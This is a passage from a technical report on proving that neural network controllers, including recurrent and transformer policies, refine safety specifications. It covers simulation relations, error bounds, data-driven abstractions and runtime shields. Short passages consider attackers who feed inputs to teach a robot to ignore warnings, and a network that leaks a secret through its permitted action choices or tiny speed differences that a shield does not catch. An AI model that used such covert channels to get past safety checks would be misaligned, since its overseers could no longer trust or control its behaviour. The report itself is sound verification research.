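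With online learning, the network's weights change while it is in use. The weights then belong to the private state, along with h, and the learning rule becomes part of the operation. A simulation would have to cover every set of weights that some sequence of inputs could produce, including sequences from an attacker trying to teach the robot to ignore warnings. The theory allows such a proof, but it would concern the learning rule as much as the network.

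A safer procedure is to train a copy, prove that the copy refines the specification, and then install it, but installing it at the wrong moment can still break the rule. Suppose the robot received a warning one step ago, so that k is 2, and the new network starts with h = 0. The robot goes at the next quiet reading, when the rule requires it to stop. This happens even though both networks have valid proofs, because the initialisation condition covers only a start from k = 0. The engineer has to either wait until three quiet readings have passed since the last warning or translate the old network's memory into a value that the new proof pairs with the current k.

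## Whether the proof can be carried out for a real network

The proof for the stopping robot fits on a page because the robot's memory takes only eight values. A trained network may carry 64 numbers from step to step, and nobody knows in advance which combinations can occur. Someone still has to find a translation that covers all the combinations that can occur and prove that it meets the three conditions.

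### What there is to find

Suppose the policy is deterministic and the specification prints the reading o and its own state k, as the stopping rule does. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this case separately, but their definitions reduce the forward rule to a search for a set S of pairs (k, h) with three properties:

- S contains the starting pair.
- For every pair in S and every permitted reading, the policy takes an action that the specification permits, and the new k and new h again form a pair in S.
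- Every k has at least one partner h in S.

The first two properties make S an inductive invariant of the specification and the policy running side by side on the same readings. It follows by induction that S contains every pair that can ever occur. It may also contain pairs that never occur, and this freedom often makes it simpler. For the stopping robot, S can be all pairs in which h lies between 0 and 1 and, whenever k is above 0,

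h ≥ 0.4 + 0.1k.

After a warning, k is 3 and h is 1, above the required 0.7. If k is 3 and h is at least 0.7, a quiet step leaves h at 0.63 or more, which satisfies the bound of 0.6 for k = 2. If k is 2 and h is at least 0.6, a quiet step leaves h at 0.54 or more, which satisfies the bound of 0.5 for k = 1. This one inequality replaces the table of eight pairs and works for every decay from 0.86 to 1. It fails for a decay of 0.71, although a robot with that decay is also correct and only needs a different S.

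Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, contrasts finite abstractions, which correspond to the table, with certificates, which correspond to the inequality. A finite abstraction is a graph of states that a simulation connects to the real system, and it tends to become too large as the system grows. A certificate is a function of the system's state that obeys a proof rule. For an invariant, the function must be positive on some set and still be positive after any step from that set. Abate describes a loop in which a neural network learns the certificate from sample runs and a solver then uses the full model to check it everywhere. The samples are enough to suggest S, but proving it requires the solver's check.

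The forward rule also requires the translation to be a correlation transformer, which is hard to show unless the translation is a program, so S has to become one. Let j be a free choice among all memory values, and then run the hidden assignment

h := j if (k, j) is in S, otherwise d(k),

where d(k) is any one partner of k. (For the stopping robot, d(k) can always be 1.) Choosing any h and then asserting that the pair is in S would not work. The resolver could pick a bad value and make the translation abort, so the finalisation condition would fail. Nobody ever has to run this program, so it doesn't matter if j has 2²⁰⁴⁸ options. What remains is to find S and check it.

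### What no algorithm can decide

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, studied networks with memory that act in a partly observable environment. They assumed that both the networks and the environment are piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are. Bounded properties, which cover a fixed number of steps, are decidable because they reduce to a finite list of linear constraints. Unbounded properties, such as "the pole eventually stands upright", are undecidable in general.

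The proof relies on an earlier result that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The same idea applies to refinement, because a policy could run a program in its memory, one step per call, and take a forbidden action only if the program halts. This policy refines the rule exactly when the program runs forever, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

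This undecidability result rules out a method that works for all networks, but not a proof for a particular one. It also assumes that the network's memory can store numbers with unlimited digits. With float32 numbers, the question is decidable in principle because the memory can take only finitely many values.

The environment can make safety undecidable too. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) points out that the safety of a vehicle or machine with nonlinear dynamics is undecidable whatever the controller is. Using refinement to compare the network with the specification avoids this problem, but the problem returns when someone analyses the specification in a particular environment.

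Verifying even a single step is hard. Marzari and colleagues note that it is NP-hard to determine whether some input in a given range leads a ReLU network to a forbidden output. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that it is #P-hard to compute what share of the feasible memory values leads to a violation for a given observation, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The proof fixes the observation, treats the memory as the network's input, and encodes a formula in the network so that the volume of violating memories gives the number of solutions. A refinement proof does not need to compute this share, since it only has to show that no reachable memory leads to a violation.

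### Following the memory through time

Akintunde and colleagues published an early method in 2019. They unrolled the network by making one copy for each time step and connecting the copies so that each passes its memory to the next. An ordinary verifier can handle the unrolled network, but the network grows with every time step.

Bound propagation through time is much cheaper. It starts with a lower and an upper bound for each memory number, calculates the bounds after one step, and repeats. Its weakness shows in a small example from Hosseini and colleagues. A network receives two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and computes

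y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁),  y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),  z′ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z),

where z is the memory and starts at 0. The bounds put y₁ between 0 and 1 and y₂ between 0 and 2. The difference y₁ − y₂ could then be as high as 1, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step. In fact z is always 0, because y₁ can never exceed y₂. The method misses this because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent.

A mixed-integer encoding keeps such connections. It introduces a variable for every quantity at every step, a linear constraint for every sum, and a 0-or-1 variable for every ReLU that indicates whether its input is positive. A solver then finds the worst case over all the variables jointly. The answer is exact, but each ReLU can double the number of cases. Hosseini and colleagues combine the two methods. They first use quick-to-compute bounds to identify ReLUs whose input is always positive or never positive,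 which leaves fewer cases for the solver.

They tested this on a simulated moon lander in wind, controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units. The question was whether the lander's angle would be within a given limit after a certain number of steps. The table shows the range of run times over three limits, with a cut-off at 10,000 seconds:

| Steps ahead | Unrolling | Mixed-integer encoding | Encoding with bounds |
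|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 6 | out of time | 93–114 s | 72–80 s |
| 10 | out of time | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

Both versions of the encoding gave a definite answer every time, but only for up to ten steps. That is enough if no task lasts longer and the memory resets for each new task. Otherwise the proof needs an invariant.

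Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants in two ways. The first search starts from the initial states and keeps adding whatever the system can reach in one more step. If a step adds nothing new, the collected states form an invariant. On the stopping robot, this search would find all eight pairs in seven steps and stop at the eighth step. The second search starts from all states, including impossible ones, and follows them forward until no bad state is left. This would take three steps on the stopping robot. By then, k is above 0 only if there has been a warning since the start, and in that case h is at least 0.81. A separate check from the true starting state covers the first few steps. The second search suits networks whose state soon depends little on earlier steps.

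Both searches were tested on balancing a pole on a cart, with four different limits on the pole's tilt. A network with two layers of 16 units passed all four in under 12 seconds each, while one with a single layer of 16 failed all four in under 3 seconds each. With a single layer of 32 units, the search proved the tightest limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two looser ones, even though the tightest limit implies them. Success therefore depends on how the search happens to go as well as on whether the claim is true. The proofs also apply only to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's physics.

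These invariants pair the policy's memory with the state of the environment. For a refinement proof, an engineer could replace the environment with the specification's k, allow any reading at each step, and use the same search to look for S. Hosseini and colleagues do not do this, but their framework appears to permit it, because a counter like k is piecewise linear.

In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) avoid unrolling by describing the reachable states with hybrid zonotopes, which are shapes defined by linear constraints together with some 0-or-1 variables. The description is exact, but it gains a 0-or-1 variable at every step for each ReLU whose input could have either sign. If a user caps the number of these variables, the method ranks the ReLUs by how much area an approximation would add, treats the highest-ranked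 ones exactly, and replaces the graph of each of the others with a triangle that contains it. Zhang and Xu show the effect of the cap on a network with 10 recurrent units, followed for 5 steps.

Their method also runs backwards, from a set of unsafe states to the starting states that lead to them, which is useful for finding runs that fail. This is not a backward simulation, because it does not compare two systems.

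### Memories that never occur

A box gives each number its own range and includes every combination of values within those ranges. For the stopping robot, the box with k from 0 to 3 and h from 0 to 1 contains the pair k = 2, h = 0. From there, the robot would go at the next quiet reading and break its rule. No sequence of readings leads to this pair, so the failure is a false alarm. When dozens of memory numbers all depend on the same history, most of the combinations in a box may be impossible.

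*Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* introduces RNN-ProVe, a method that tries to exclude infeasible combinations of memory values and environment states. While the policy trains, RNN-ProVe records which memory values occur in which states, then uses these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a memory value is feasible in a given state. To check a state, it samples memory values at random, keeps those classified as feasible, runs the policy on each, and reports the share that leads to an undesired action.

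In the main test, a robot crosses a grid and must avoid obstacles it can see only from adjacent cells. For comparison, the researchers also sampled memory values without the classifier and adapted an older method to calculate the violating volume exactly.

| Grid | Memory numbers | Violations without the classifier | Violations found by RNN-ProVe | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.9% | 1.4%, margin 1.0 | 1.4%, in 223 s |
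| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.2% | 13.4%, margin 1.1 | 13.0%, in 1,051 s |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.9% | 0.8%, margin 2.6 | out of time after 45 minutes |

The margins are in percentage points, at a stated confidence of 99%. Each RNN-ProVe run drew a million memory values and took under 0.03 seconds, not counting classifier training. On the smallest grid, most violations found without the classifier came from impossible memory values. RNN-ProVe also handled a task in which two robots push a box together, with up to 32 numbers in memory, and found violation rates of 1.2% and 1.7%.

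The certificate is statistical. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed to keep the sampling error below ε with confidence 1 − δ as ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). An error of 2 percentage points at 99.95% confidence takes about 10,400 samples, and an error of one in a million at 99% confidence would take about 2.6 trillion. No number of samples can show that the violation rate is exactly zero, which is what refinement requires.

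The classifier can also introduce errors. It learns which memories are possible from training runs, so it may reject a memory that only an attacker's inputs would produce. The stated margin also seems too narrow for the largest grid. The classifier was wrong on 1.64% of its test data and accepted 127,015 of the million random memories. If it were wrong equally often on random memories, up to 16,400 of the accepted ones, about 13%, could be impossible, but the certificate adds only 1.64% to its margin.

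The result is also a share of memory values, not a probability of accidents, because a memory that arises once a year counts as much as one that arises every minute. RNN-ProVe is a fast way to find weak spots in a policy and compare policies. It can refute a refinement if someone confirms that one of the violating memories occurs, but it cannot prove that a refinement holds.

### Extracting a finite automaton

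Another approach replaces the network with a model small enough to verify completely. In 2021, Carr and colleagues proposed extracting a finite automaton from a trained recurrent policy. The method divides the possible memory values into groups, each of which becomes one state of the automaton.

For the stopping robot, one could round h to the nearest tenth, which puts 0.729 and 0.6561 in the same group, 0.7. After a quiet reading, 0.729 becomes 0.6561 and stays in the group, while 0.6561 becomes 0.59049 and leaves it. An automaton that covers everything the network can do must allow both moves, so it can stay at 0.7 forever. The real robot never does this, but the rule permits endless stopping, so the proof still succeeds. An automaton that kept only the more common move would be simpler, but a proof about it would not carry over to the network.

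The number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the memory. For a memory of 64 numbers, dividing each number into ten ranges gives 10⁶⁴ groups, so the approach has worked only for small networks.

An algorithm called L* builds an automaton without inspecting the network's memory. It relies on the system's responses to particular input sequences and on checks of whether a proposed automaton is correct. Running the network gives the responses. Checking an automaton is itself a verification problem, and people often test random sequences instead. If warnings are rare in those sequences, the tests can easily miss a robot that ignores the tenth consecutive warning. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) proves that the algorithm is correct, but L* can still build a wrong automaton if the responses or checks are wrong.

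An extracted automaton is still useful as a guess at an intermediate specification. An engineer can prove first that the automaton refines the rule, and then that the network refines the automaton. The first proof is easy because the automaton is finite. The second again needs a set S, now made up of pairs of automaton states and memory values.

### Transformers

A transformer's memory h is its window of recent inputs. If the window contains only readings, a surrounding program can fill it with any readings, so there are no impossible memories to exclude. The last three readings also determine k. The set S is therefore easy to write down, but the network must choose a permitted action for every possible window.

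The stopping rule with a window of 20 readings has about a million possible windows, and a computer can try each one. With a window of 100 readings, it has about 10³⁰. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows of 1,000 tokens.

If the context can grow without limit, the proof also has to cover every context length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a given transformer encoder (a transformer that reads its whole input at once) accepts at least one input. This question is undecidable for encoders as theorists usually define them. It becomes decidable if the encoder uses fixed-width arithmetic, as real ones do, but some versions are still NEXPTIME-hard, which means that even checking a correct guess can take exponential time.

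Tools for transformers are also scarce. Marzari and colleagues' comparison includes only one, which checks the robustness of a single step, and they do not consider it ready for reinforcement-learning policies.

### Proofs written by AI agents

Verification takes a lot of human labour, and AI agents greatly reduced it during 2026. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gave an example from the proofs about seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, in which two general reasoning models identified the project but could not use its specialised proof command correctly. By the autumn, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, had used agents to verify xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, and the whole project took 102 days and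 uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. The proof assistant Rocq checked every step, so nobody had to read the proof.

A second project used simulation, the method of this report. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, proved that a processor that executes instructions out of order refines a specification that executes them in order, one at a time. They divided the proof into several refinements with intermediate specifications, and agents wrote most of it. The agents needed approval to change the agreed design or specifications but could freely change invariants and auxiliary lemmas, because these do not affect the final theorem. The set S for a neural policy would be treated like an invariant. An agent could find it by any means, and nobody would need to understand it as long as a trusted checker confirmed its three properties.

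Neither project involved a neural network, and networks may well be harder. Someone who designs a lock or a buffer has a reason to believe that it works, and the proof makes that reason exact. Lee and Kang's theorem holds for any number of cores because one argument covers every core. Training does not produce a reason of this kind, so the shortest proof about a trained network may be a very long list of cases. Some networks probably have a simple structure that an agent could discover, but we don't know how common they are.

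More capable agents also do not change the decidability results. With exact arithmetic, any proof system they use will have no proof for some networks that do refine their specification. With real arithmetic, a proof always exists but may be far too long to write down.

A checker also does not verify that the theorem is the right one. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the core of the Lean proof assistant checks proofs, not statements, so a valid proof may establish something other than what its authors intended. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's main theorem about xv6 describes exactly what may appear on the screen when a user types certain commands. It does not guarantee that anything appears, or that one process cannot read another's data, and they do not claim that xv6 is free of bugs. Agents wrote the proofs, but the two researchers were heavily involved in designing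 the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

Agents can help with specifications too, but not reliably. In Lee and Kang's project, an agent noticed that one of the human-designed specifications allowed behaviour it should have excluded, and proposed the correct fix. But when an agent extended another specification to cover a new kind of instruction, it placed a memory write too late, and the researchers had to suggest a different approach. Both specifications described hardware that experts already understood in detail. The stopping rule is even easier to specify because it fits in one line. But nobody has defined a rule such as "do not deceive the user" precisely enough to start a proof.

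## Approximate simulation relations and their error bounds

Under exact refinement, a controller fails if it deviates from the specification at all. A policy that stops for a fourth step with probability 0.501 fails a specification that requires 1/2, and a softmax policy fails any rule that forbids an action. An approximate simulation relation allows such deviations, with a stated error. It can also relate a complicated system to a simpler model that approximates it, so that an analyst can work with two state variables instead of five. The resulting guarantee is weaker than an exact one, and it usually weakens further with every step.

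### Coupling two random systems

A prover compares two random systems by running them on shared random numbers. For example, suppose the specification stops for a fourth step with probability 0.5 and the policy does so with probability 0.501. The prover draws u uniformly between 0 and 1, and the specification stops if u is below 0.5, while the policy stops if u is below 0.501. Each system keeps its original stopping probability, and they disagree only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.501, which has probability 0.001. With independent random numbers, they would disagree half the time. A joint distribution that preserves each system's probabilities in this way is called a coupling, and the prover may choose the coupling that gives the most agreement.

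Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate (2017), in *Verification of General Markov Decision Processes by Approximate Similarity Relations*, use couplings to define a relation with two errors, ε for outputs and δ for probabilities. Their systems have states, inputs and outputs, with a distance between outputs. An interface turns each input of the abstract system into an input of the concrete one, and it may use the current states of both. A relation R between abstract and concrete states is an (ε, δ)-approximate simulation if it meets three conditions:

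- Related states have outputs at most ε apart.
- From any related states and for any abstract input, some coupling of the next states puts them in R with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Some coupling of the starting states puts them in R with probability at least 1 − δ.

The two systems therefore stay related from time 0 to time N with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴺ⁺¹, and as long as they do, their outputs differ by at most ε. It follows that every controller for the abstract system has a counterpart for the concrete one with

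Pr(concrete run satisfies A) ≥ Pr(abstract run satisfies A shrunk by ε) − γ,  γ = 1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ⁺¹,

for every property A of runs of that length. Shrinking "stay within 0.5 degrees" by 0.2, for example, gives "stay within 0.3 degrees".

That example comes from a model of an office building with five state variables, where the air temperature had to stay within 0.5 degrees of a target for six five-minute steps. Haesaert and colleagues calculated how much output error each δ requires for one simplified model with two variables. The last two columns follow from the theorem.

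| δ | ε, in degrees | Band left for the simple model | γ over six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.153 | ±0.347 | 0.469 |
| 0.01 | 0.201 | ±0.299 | 0.059 |
| 0.001 | 0.238 | ±0.262 | 0.006 |

They used the middle row. The simple model stays in its narrower band with probability at least 0.743, which guarantees that the full model stays within 0.5 degrees with probability at least 0.684. In 100,000 simulated runs, the full model stayed within 0.5 degrees 99.9% of the time. Of the 31 percentage points between the guarantee and the simulation, the narrower band accounts for about 14, the software's grid for about 10, and γ for about 6.

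Over long periods, γ dominates the error bound. In a second building, δ was 0.073 and the controller ran for 200 steps, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability that the system and its abstraction stay related throughout is below one in a million. In the simulation, the outputs differed by more than ε at only four steps, and each time the controller reset its copy of the abstract state and continued.

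The output error stays bounded if the dynamics multiply every difference between two states by at most L, where L < 1, and each step adds a new difference of at most c. The total then never exceeds c/(1 − L). Without its cut at 0.5, the stopping robot's memory h has L = 0.9, so a rounding error of at most c per step never moves h by more than 10c. The cut invalidates this bound because it can send two nearly equal values to 0 and 0.5.

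The output error ε makes more sense for a steering angle or a speed than for discrete actions. "Stop" and "go" are either the same or different, so ε is of little use for a rule about them, and δ has to account for the whole error.

Approximate relations also chain. If one system simulates a second with errors ε₁ and δ₁, and the second simulates a third with errors ε₂ and δ₂, then the first simulates the third with errors ε₁ + ε₂ and δ₁ + δ₂. An engineer could use this to account separately for the errors from simplifying a network and from quantising it.

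### A specification that sometimes aborts

The exact theory can produce a similar bound if the specification contains the error. Chen and colleagues do not discuss this construction, but it follows from their definitions.

Suppose each call to the specification begins with a hidden random choice that makes it abort with probability δ. An aborted run scores zero, so carrying a loss function back through the new operation gives 1 − δ times the result for the old one. Suppose also that a policy samples its actions and meets two conditions. First, for every reading, and from every memory value that rep pairs with the specification's state, the policy takes a permitted action with probability at least 1 − δ. Second, a version of the policy that samples only from the permitted actions passes the forward check against the original specification.

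The real policy then passes the check against the aborting specification, with the same rep. Its permitted actions contribute at least 1 − δ times the score of the obedient version, and its forbidden actions contribute at least zero because no score is negative. The check can skip memory values that arise only after a forbidden action.

Each call multiplies the guarantee by 1 − δ, so a surrounding program that makes at most T calls keeps at least (1 − δ)ᵀ of whatever probability the original specification guaranteed:

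| δ | After 1,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 36.8% | practically 0 |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 36.8% |
| 0.000000001 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

At ten steps per second, a thousand steps take under two minutes and a million take about 28 hours. An error rate that looks negligible in a short test can leave almost no guarantee for a day of operation. No better bound holds for every surrounding program, because if warnings arrive at every step and the policy disobeys each one independently with probability δ, it completes T steps without a violation with probability exactly (1 − δ)ᵀ.

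Designers who want the guarantee to continue after a violation can instead keep the counter k running by using the biased coin described earlier for softmax policies.

Neither version gives a useful bound for a deterministic network with a rare flaw. From the memory value at which the flaw appears, the network violates the specification with probability 1, so δ would have to be 1. A low failure rate in tests does not justify a smaller δ, because δ has to hold in every situation. The same problem arises for a policy that draws its random numbers in advance, because the stored numbers already determine its actions.

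### Which system has to match the other

Haesaert and colleagues require a corresponding concrete input for each abstract input. This suits an engineer who designs a controller for a simple model and then wants to run it on the real machine. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) uses a relation in the same direction, so every policy for the abstract model yields a controller for the real system.

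Verifying an existing network requires every input it may send to the robot to have a match in the abstract model, because the specification has to permit everything the network does. Synthesis requires only that every abstract input have a concrete match. Suppose the abstract model has a single input, "stop", and the robot accepts both "stop" and "go". A controller that always stops carries over to the robot, but a trained network may output "go", which has no match in the abstract model. In synthesis the designer can make the open choices well, whereas refinement has to hold even for the worst choices.

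The distinction disappears when no inputs are left to choose. If a known network controls a known machine, and the abstract model also runs without inputs, the three conditions are the same in both directions. Haesaert and colleagues' bound then applies to the existing network, but only in that environment.

A mistake about direction can undermine a safety proof. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026), in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems*, work with barrier functions. A barrier function b is at least zero in the safe states, and in every state some input prevents it from falling too fast, so a controller can keep the system safe. They carry a barrier from a simple system to a complicated one with

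b₂(x) = b₁(Π(x)) − φ(V),

where Π(x) is the simple state that best matches x, V measures how poor the match is, and φ turns V into a safety margin. At each step, a filter changes the planned input as little as it can while respecting b₂.

They tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor, using a barrier designed for a point that can accelerate in any direction. The planned path ran into obstacles, but the filtered flight avoided them. This did not test the margin, because the best match for the quadrotor is a point with the same position and velocity, which makes both V and φ(V) zero.

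The proof has a larger gap. Their interface turns every quadrotor input into an input for the point, but a barrier requires that the quadrotor can reproduce an input that keeps the point safe. The proof treats the barrier condition as true for every input, even though the definition guarantees only one input that satisfies it. The point can brake at once, but a level quadrotor must tilt before it can push sideways. If it is level and flying straight at an obstacle when it reaches the edge of the transferred safe set, no thrust satisfies the condition. The simulated flight shows that the filter can work, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will work for the quadrotor.

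### Abstractions built from data

The relations described so far require a known model of the machine. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds relations from recorded steps of a machine whose model is unknown. The method divides the state space into cells and collects samples for each cell and action, each recording where one state in the cell went. It then uses a known limit on how strongly the next state depends on the current one (a Lipschitz constant) to expand each sample into a box containing every point that the cell's other states would have reached under the same noise.

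Counting the boxes that lie entirely inside a target gives a lower estimate of the probability of reaching it, and counting those that touch it gives an upper estimate. A standard correction for finite samples then widens the interval between them. The resulting relation combines both directions, since each abstract action has a concrete match, as in synthesis, and the intervals cover every transition probability the machine could have, as in verification.

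The word "factored" means that the method estimates each coordinate of the next state separately, which requires the noise in different coordinates to be independent. This leaves far fewer probabilities to estimate than a flat abstraction, which treats each combination of coordinates as one target. The table gives lower bounds on the probability of completing a task, such as swinging up a pendulum, with at least 95% confidence in each experiment:

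| System | State variables | Flat, 1,000 samples | Factored, 1,000 samples | Flat, 25,000 samples | Factored, 25,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 35.0% | 49.4% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 0.1% | 26.8% | 86.1% | 92.2% |
| Planar robot | 4 | out of memory | 50.2% | out of memory | 86.8% |

The sample counts are per cell and action. The planar robot has 810,000 cells and nine actions, so its best result required about 180 billion simulated steps, which would be too many to run on a physical robot.

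Nazeri and colleagues put the uncertainty into the transition probabilities partly because errors that accumulate over time give poor bounds for long tasks. Their method has a different weakness over long periods, because finite data can't distinguish an impossible transition from one that has not happened yet. The upper bound on every transition probability is therefore above zero. For a rule with no time limit, such as "never enter this region", the worst case then has some chance of a violation at every step, so the guaranteed probability of satisfying the rule is zero.

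Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) verify an existing controller in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*. Their largest example is a simulated robot with two position coordinates and 24 range readings, driven by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. A neural-network encoder compresses these 26 numbers to two. Many full states share one compressed point and may move to different places, so the abstraction allows a set of next points and adds a bound on the error of the learned dynamics. If every abstract path from a cell reaches the goal without touching an obstacle, the robot will do the same from every state that maps to that cell.

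This succeeded for about 48% of the compressed space, and building the abstraction took about an hour and three quarters. Some cells cannot pass because they contain both safe and unsafe starting points. Reed and colleagues give a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵, but only for the step that maps obstacles and goals into the compressed space by sampling. The bounds on the robot's movement depend on assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are and whether there was enough data to learn them, and Reed and colleagues give no probability that these assumptions hold.

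### Confidence and hostile surroundings

A confidence of 1 − β means that the method gives a valid result for at least that share of the datasets it might have received. β is not a failure rate per run. If an unrepresentative dataset leads to a faulty certificate, the certificate is faulty for every robot with the same network. The network also has to be final before the data is collected, since a network trained on the same samples is not independent of them.

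Such a result could still support a claim about every surrounding program if its probability guarantee applies to all cases at once, rather than to each case separately. Nazeri and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, their bound holds for all controllers at once, so an engineer may choose a controller after studying the data. Similarly, if, with confidence 1 − β, a relation covers every memory value and every reading, an attacker gains nothing by seeing the data before choosing the readings.

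In the experiments of Nazeri and colleagues and of Reed and colleagues, the sampled system includes the environment, so a new obstacle or source of noise makes it a different system. To support a claim about every surrounding program, an engineer would have to sample the policy alone, as a map from (h, o) to the next h and the action. A deterministic policy has no noise to estimate, so the only uncertainty is about untested (h, o) pairs. Without further assumptions, samples can only bound the share of bad pairs, as with RNN-ProVe, and this doesn't rule out an attack that uses a single bad pair.

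The engineer therefore needs a reason why one sample is enough to cover many cases. A Lipschitz constant can provide that reason, but *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) uses monotonicity instead. In a monotone system, a larger state, input or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state. The next state measured from a high starting point under the largest disturbance is therefore an upper limit on the next state from every lower starting point. The guarantee holds in the worst case, with no confidence level, although the paper uses it to construct controllers instead of checking existing ones.

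The stopping robot's memory is monotone, since a higher h or o never gives a lower next h. Four measured steps are then enough to prove the rule for every memory value:

| h before | Reading o | h after | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | h never becomes negative |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | after any warning, h is at least 1 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.63 | if h was at least 0.7, it is still at least 0.63 |
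| 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 | if h was at least 0.6, it is still at least 0.54 |

Together these steps give the inequality h ≥ 0.4 + 0.1k from the earlier proof and show that the robot stops whenever it must. They use data in place of the network's formula, but still require knowing that the network is monotone, which ordinary training gives no reason to expect. Using a Lipschitz constant instead of monotonicity would require samples that cover the whole memory space, which is infeasible when the memory consists of 64 numbers.

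### Partial observation and policy memory

In the work of Haesaert and colleagues, a controller carried over to the concrete system stores the abstract state, the last concrete state and the original controller's memory. But it also reads the concrete system's complete state at every step, which a robot with a noisy sensor cannot do.

Reed and colleagues use a controller with no memory. Its inputs are the robot's range readings and the direction of the goal, but not the robot's position. The analysis treats the position and the readings as one large state. Reed and colleagues do not try a recurrent policy, but one would fit the same scheme if its hidden state h were added to that large state. The encoder would then have to compress h as well.

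*Active Perception and Control from PrSTL Specifications* (2021) handles partial observation by replacing the unknown state with a belief, described by a mean and a covariance. It builds an abstraction that can imitate every path the belief can take, so if no plan works for the abstraction, none works for the original system. The relation connects two systems whose states are beliefs, so it does not cover a trained network's memory h, which need not encode a belief. To use it for a recurrent policy, a prover would first have to relate h to the belief and bound the error of that step too.

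None of these relations measures what an adversary can infer, and a tolerance on outputs can hide a leak. Suppose a robot drives 0.001 metres per second faster whenever a secret bit is 1. With ε = 0.001, the robot still matches a model whose speed does not depend on the bit, but anyone who can measure the robot's speed precisely enough can learn the bit.

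## Networks built or wrapped so that refinement holds

A simulation proof for a neural policy is hard mainly because someone has to describe which memory values can occur with which states of the specification. Designers can avoid this work by putting a small program between the network and the motors, or by restricting the network to a form that a computer can check completely.

### Shields

A shield is a small program that tracks the specification's state and blocks forbidden actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning in two forms. A preemptive shield gives the network a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield replaces the network's chosen action only if it is forbidden, so engineers can add one to a network that is already trained.

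Their example is a controller that opens and closes the valve of a water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while 0 to 1 litres per second flow out. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flows out.

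To find such limits, Alshiekh and colleagues combine the specification with a rough model of the tank into a game with 602 states, in which the environment picks each observation and the shield picks each action. An algorithm computes the states from which the shield can avoid a violation forever, and the shield permits every action that is certain to keep the game in those states. If the model is right, no violation occurs. The shield also interferes as little as possible, since it forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation whatever the network did next.

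### A proof that ignores the network

The delivery robot's stopping rule needs no model of the environment, because stopping is always permitted. A post-posed shield for this rule keeps the counter k and runs the following program at each call:

h := f(h, o); k := 3 if o = 1, otherwise max(k − 1, 0); a := stop if k > 0, otherwise g(h).

Here f and g can be any networks, and the memory h can be any size. The private state is the pair (k, h), and the specification is the earlier one that reveals o and k. The proof below applies the definitions of Chen and colleagues, who do not discuss shields.

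Let rep keep k and set h by free choice among all memory values. The three conditions are then easy to check:

- Initialisation: when k is 0, rep allows every h, including the network's starting value.
- Operation: both programs update k in the same way. If the new k is above 0, both stop. If it is 0, the specification permits whatever the network picks. The new h is always one that rep allows, because rep allows them all. As in the earlier proof, the resolver on the specification's side can use o and k to match the shielded robot's choices.
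- Finalisation: choosing a value for h and then discarding it has no effect.

Since rep contains no print, if or while, the forward theorem applies. For an unshielded network, the hard part was finding a suitable set S of pairs (k, h). With the shield, S is the set of all pairs.

The proof assumes only that f and g always return a value, so it still holds after retraining, quantisation or a change in batch size. It also holds if an attacker plants memories through the network's inputs. These can influence which permitted action the network picks, but the shield still blocks every forbidden one. The shield counts in whole numbers from 0 to 3, so rounding cannot affect it. A real network may crash or hang, so the shield needs a deadline after which it stops the robot.

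### What a shield does not fix

As before, the specification must reveal everything that may influence the network's choices, including inputs the shield never uses, such as a camera image.

A shield that checks one action at a time does not stop the network from leaking secrets. Suppose the network's memory contains a customer's address. On quiet steps the robot may either stop or go, so the network could encode the address in its choices. The simplest protection is to keep the address out of the network's inputs. This kind of shield also can't make the guard robot check each entrance with probability 1/2, because either entrance is permitted on any one night. To guarantee that probability, the shield would have to pick the entrance at random itself.

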